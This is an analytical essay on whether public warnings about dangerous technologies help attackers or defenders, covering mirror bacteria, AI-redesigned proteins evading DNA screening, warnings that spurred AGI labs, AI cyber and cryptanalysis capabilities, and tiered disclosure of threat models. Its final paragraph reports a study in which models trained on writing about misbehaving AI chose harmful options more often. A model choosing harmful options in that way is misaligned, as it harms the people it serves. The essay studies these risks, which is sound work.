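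Adamala and colleagues, most of whom were at first sceptical of the danger, estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They wanted no new restrictions on related work, such as making individual mirror molecules for use as drugs.

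They also accepted in the technical report that publishing would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, which isn't always the best way to reduce a threat. Their main argument for publishing was that silence would not have prevented mirror bacteria, because well-meaning scientists were already moving towards them and would probably have added some of the most dangerous features for ordinary laboratory reasons. Asking the whole field to avoid making these bacteria also required telling it what they were.

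Their other argument was about misuse. They estimated that succeeding within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised suppliers. A malicious group couldn't do that alone, but it could wait for legitimate scientists to do most of the work and publish it. A warning that stopped the legitimate work would therefore deprive attackers of help they needed and give them very little they could use in the near term. They thought the discussion should start while the barriers were still high, because technical progress would lower them anyway.

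Cohen was warning about an existing weapon that scientists at large had no power to withdraw, and al-Zawahiri concluded from such warnings that the weapons were easy to make. Readers of the mirror-life article, by contrast, learn that mirror life is extremely hard to make, and the people most likely to make it read *Science*. Those people also had little to lose by stopping, because the foreseeable benefits were small.

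The early results are encouraging. James Smith, one of the 38 authors, told 80,000 Hours that everyone who had said they wanted to make mirror life had joined the discussion and now opposed making it. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells. Smith also cites a British government note that says their creation should be prevented, and a German expert committee that endorsed the analysis of the risks.

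Smith directs a fund that promotes these discussions, so he isn't a neutral judge of their success. A committee's recommendation also doesn't bind a laboratory. It is unclear how much of the change came from publicity, because several of the leading would-be builders changed their minds while working on the analysis, before the public had heard of it. Contacting researchers privately might have stopped the known projects. The public warning was for people nobody could have listed in advance, such as students choosing a subject or officials at a foreign funding agency, and their decisions are the hardest to observe.

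Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin who did not help write the warning, doubted that mirror cells would be a threat any time soon. He compared the proposed restrictions to banning the transistor out of worry about cybercrime 30 years later. His objection is strongest where the restrictions would affect useful research. Researchers in the United States and China want to build a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, because it might help them manufacture drugs. Nobody knows how much closer a mirror ribosome would bring anyone to making a living mirror cell, and the argument over whether to allow it continues.

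Smith answers doubts of this kind by arguing that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If scientists pause and the danger turns out to be small, they can resume, but if they publish the enabling steps and the danger turns out to be real, they can't take the knowledge back. That is a good argument for caution about the research, and it also applies to the warning, which nobody can take back either.

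How much harm the warning does depends on whether the barriers hold. Smith now worries most about people who might want to make mirror bacteria to cause harm, and who have learned from eminent scientists that it may be the worst biological threat anyone has described. Most of the synthetic biologists he has asked expect it to become possible in 10 to 30 years, but he thinks they haven't allowed for how much AI could speed up the work. He says that his co-author George Church thinks it could happen within a couple of years. If Church is right, the warning has given defenders much less time than its authors expected, and they would need to restrict the crucial components quickly.

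The tone has also changed since the article. In the interview, Smith says life with mirror bacteria could be like living in a world where people "catch Ebola from trees". The article made its case without a vivid comparison. Smith is trying to recruit, because only about ten people work on the problem full-time, and the comparison probably helps. But it also makes the threat stand out more to everyone else who hears it.

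### A warning with the details held back

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, also published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders sometimes missed them. This problem was closer to a software flaw. The defenders were few and easy to identify, and a partial fix was possible. The researchers told the defenders privately and worked with them on a patch before publishing.

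They then used tiered disclosure. The public article describes the problem and the improvement, while an independent biosecurity organisation holds the sensitive data and code and vets anyone who asks for them. The article reveals that the patched software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. An attacker who reads it learns that a gap remains, but would have to find out which designs get through.

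## Warnings about AI

The researchers who found the gap in DNA screening knew which few defenders needed to hear about it first. Most warnings about AI reach a far larger audience, with more kinds of people who might respond badly. A company or government that hears how powerful AI could become may decide to build it before anyone else does. A criminal may learn that an existing model is worth trying, and a foreign intelligence agency may learn that others have already succeeded in a search it thought hopeless.

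### Builders and states

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years warning that such AI could wipe out humanity. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the London company DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

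Altman had taken part in some of these decisions, and other first-hand accounts fit his, though he may have been needling a critic. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, has said he spoke at a 2010 conference to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who then put money into the company. Yudkowsky's institute, which Thiel helped fund, ran the conference. Another founder, Shane Legg, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk that people were almost certainly going to develop AI anyway, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI that December.

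These founders believed the warning, and it gave them a reason to build AI. Anyone who accepts that AI will be powerful and dangerous, and who trusts themselves more than their rivals, can also conclude that they should build it. Those who most overrate their own carefulness are the most likely to reach this conclusion, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

It is harder to say how much of this the warnings caused. Yudkowsky's institute set out in 2000 to speed up AI, before he came to think it dangerous, and its conferences attracted enthusiasts as well as people worried about it. Commercial progress would probably have drawn similar people before long. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within months Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding for their tiny company. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper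 that introduced the design behind modern language models, was mainly an attempt to improve translation.

Warnings about advanced AI probably influenced who led the field more than whether anyone would build it. They may have brought its development forward by a few years, which would be harmful if safety research needed that time. But they also recruited many of the early safety researchers, and nobody knows how that research would have gone without the warnings.

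People often compare this history with that of the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022) treats this as a cautionary tale. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, just as the American one was starting, so the United States had no rival in the race for most of the war. Belfield's other example is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear planning believing that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and learned in 1961 that it had four of them.

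Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission only months earlier. The mistake was to keep racing without finding out whether Germany was still trying to build a bomb. His warning was also private. Warning only the people who can act is usually safer, but it doesn't help when they respond by building what they were warned about.

More than a billion people now use AI, so companies and governments learn almost nothing new from a general warning that it could be very powerful. In terms of the earlier break-even example, *p* is close to *q*, so even a small gain for defenders makes the warning worthwhile. Narrower claims can still do harm. For example, a government may not yet believe that the first country to automate AI research will dominate the others, and someone who makes this claim to argue for caution may persuade it to hurry. Claims about a race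 deserve the most care because they give listeners a reason to speed up and, as Belfield's cases show, they can be wrong.

### Would-be misusers

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Five days later OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

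Criminals probably learned nothing from seeing hospitals named, since they have been extorting hospitals for years. The announcement about Astra was more informative because a company that had tested the model at length, without the restrictions ordinary users face, was saying it was unusually good at this kind of work. That would be useful to Bostrom's attacker, who has time to examine only a few options.

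But an attacker who follows the hint has to use a model that OpenAI controls. OpenAI announced the restriction along with the danger, and it can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Developers can't do any of that once people are running a downloaded model on their own machines. Publishing a finding that such a model could help with an attack is therefore riskier. A finding about a restricted model may also lead some attackers to look for a downloadable one that is nearly as good.

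A warning gives defenders a reason to act before attacks arrive. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes the letter's signatories on a "defenders' window" in which organisations could use AI to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. Regulators learn which models need scrutiny, which is hard to work out from outside the companies. The companies also benefit, because a warning that a product is extraordinarily capable is good advertising, and Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But holding back the capability costs money, so a restriction makes the warning more believable.

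Developers have issued similar warnings about biology, and one study directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices working in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

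So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit.

The result can't show what later models do, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. It also doesn't apply to trained biologists. Sumnima Singh writes in the magazine *AI Frontiers* that most studies of AI and biological risk test novices, although experts could also misuse AI's help. The Anthropic research mentioned earlier did find a meaningful benefit for PhD-level biologists.

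A novice who believed the warnings in 2025 would probably have got stuck, much as al-Qaeda did with anthrax, so those early warnings may have done little harm at the time. But people can still read them, and anyone whose interest they raised can now try again with a better model. Developers who want to use a result like this one to reassure the public need to repeat the trial with each major generation of models.

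### Announcing a weakness while withholding it

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding such attacks. The world was already replacing older algorithms with "post-quantum" ones, designed to withstand future quantum computers, and cryptographers were still testing some of the candidates.

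AI companies also found weaknesses that affected systems in use, and they handled those very differently. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report, says the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied.

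On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use, but didn't say which. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries, presumably because a rival could use a timeline to judge how hard the search had been.

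Private warnings alone could not have been enough, because almost every organisation with a computer network will eventually have to change its software. But readers started narrowing down the secret within hours. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list of algorithms the NSA wanted operators to check for that one widely used family was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA had been recommending much the same choices for years, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack.

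In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) describes how the rumours also narrowed in about two weeks, from "encryption is broken" to a claim about how much protection one family of cryptographic algorithms had lost. Nobody has confirmed the claim. If it is right, Cook estimates that the energy for a single attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion, which would limit such attacks mostly to states.

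Readers can learn something from the official texts alone, without any of the guesswork. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, had already argued publicly in September that AI might break the encryption behind messaging and web browsing. The announcement showed that part of this was true. An intelligence agency deciding whether to spend a large computing budget on the search now knows that there is something to find and that AI can find it. However, if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third group might well have done so without any hint.

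Saying nothing might also have given the secret away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme. Cryptographers who suddenly stopped discussing one family of algorithms would have left a similar clue.

Withholding the details hurt defenders less here than in the botulinum case, where other laboratories needed the genetic sequence to work on a remedy. Hurst and Valsorda disagree about what is broken, but both recommend moving to the new standards quickly. Speed matters because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and an upgrade can't protect data they have already copied.

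The secrecy still has drawbacks. Some organisations can't switch at once and must choose an older algorithm as a stopgap without knowing which ones are sound. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says the people who know have promised secrecy, which leaves everyone else to work from "breadcrumbs". Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces a post in which the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told the public to assume that two very broad classes of algorithm were affected. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, argues that communicating responsibly can mean waiting, and thinks the rumours had made the situation sound far worse than it was. But rumours spread most easily while the people who know are waiting, so a short official statement early may do less damage than a fuller one later.

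The request to pause concerns making discoveries as well as announcing them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

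That is a good reason not to expect a pause to keep the weaknesses secret for ever, but a delay could still be valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, whereas Hurst notes that Britain's timetable gives organisations with the most important systems until the start of 2031. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. A pause gives everyone more time to upgrade if rivals depend on stealing that work, but it mainly keeps defenders ignorant if rivals are making the same progress alone. The mirror-life scientists could recommend stopping with more confidence because hardly anyone needed mirror bacteria, whereas defenders need to know which codes are weak.

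### Publishing threat models

A threat model is a document describing what could go wrong with a system and what its makers have done about it. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) argue in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that software companies should make theirs public. Customers could then see which dangers the designers had considered, and hospitals, for example, could compare medical devices before buying one. The obvious objection is that a published threat model would show attackers how to attack the product. Kohnfelder and Shostack answer that determined attackers will work this out for themselves anyway, and that a threat model describes how a product is protected. If publishing it seems dangerous, they argue, the product probably has a real flaw that the company should fix.

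They don't want companies to publish everything. They would remove confidential details first, and they concede that omitting a real, unaddressed threat gives attackers a good hint. They argue from experience and examples, and leave measuring the effects to others.

The argument works for an AI company's plans to protect its models from theft, because the company can fix the flaws it finds. It is much weaker for biological misuse, where a threat model describes weaknesses in public health and human immunity that an AI company can't redesign.

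In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss documents closer to this second kind. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they want to break AI catastrophes into steps and estimate how likely each step is. One method they review comes from nuclear safety and lists the combinations of failures that are enough to cause an accident. A reactor operator can use the list to decide where to add a backup. When the danger is a deliberate attack, the same list shows an attacker the shortest routes, and the probabilities show which step stops most attempts.

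Jackson and colleagues call for "transparent and tiered disclosure". To do this, a developer could publish the general scenarios, main assumptions and overall estimate, and show the individual steps only to vetted reviewers. The public would then have to trust the reviewers, an arrangement that critics of secrecy in biosecurity already dislike. It works better if the reviewers are independent of the developer and free to say publicly that an estimate is wrong, even when they can't say exactly why.

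AI models also learn from published accounts of AI going wrong, and some researchers worry that this could make the models behave worse. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful options noticeably more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This is not an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because no attacker is searching for an idea and the text could affect a model even if no human ever read it. The remedy is also simpler, since developers can filter the documents out of the training data or add examples of good behavior without asking anybody to stop publishing warnings.
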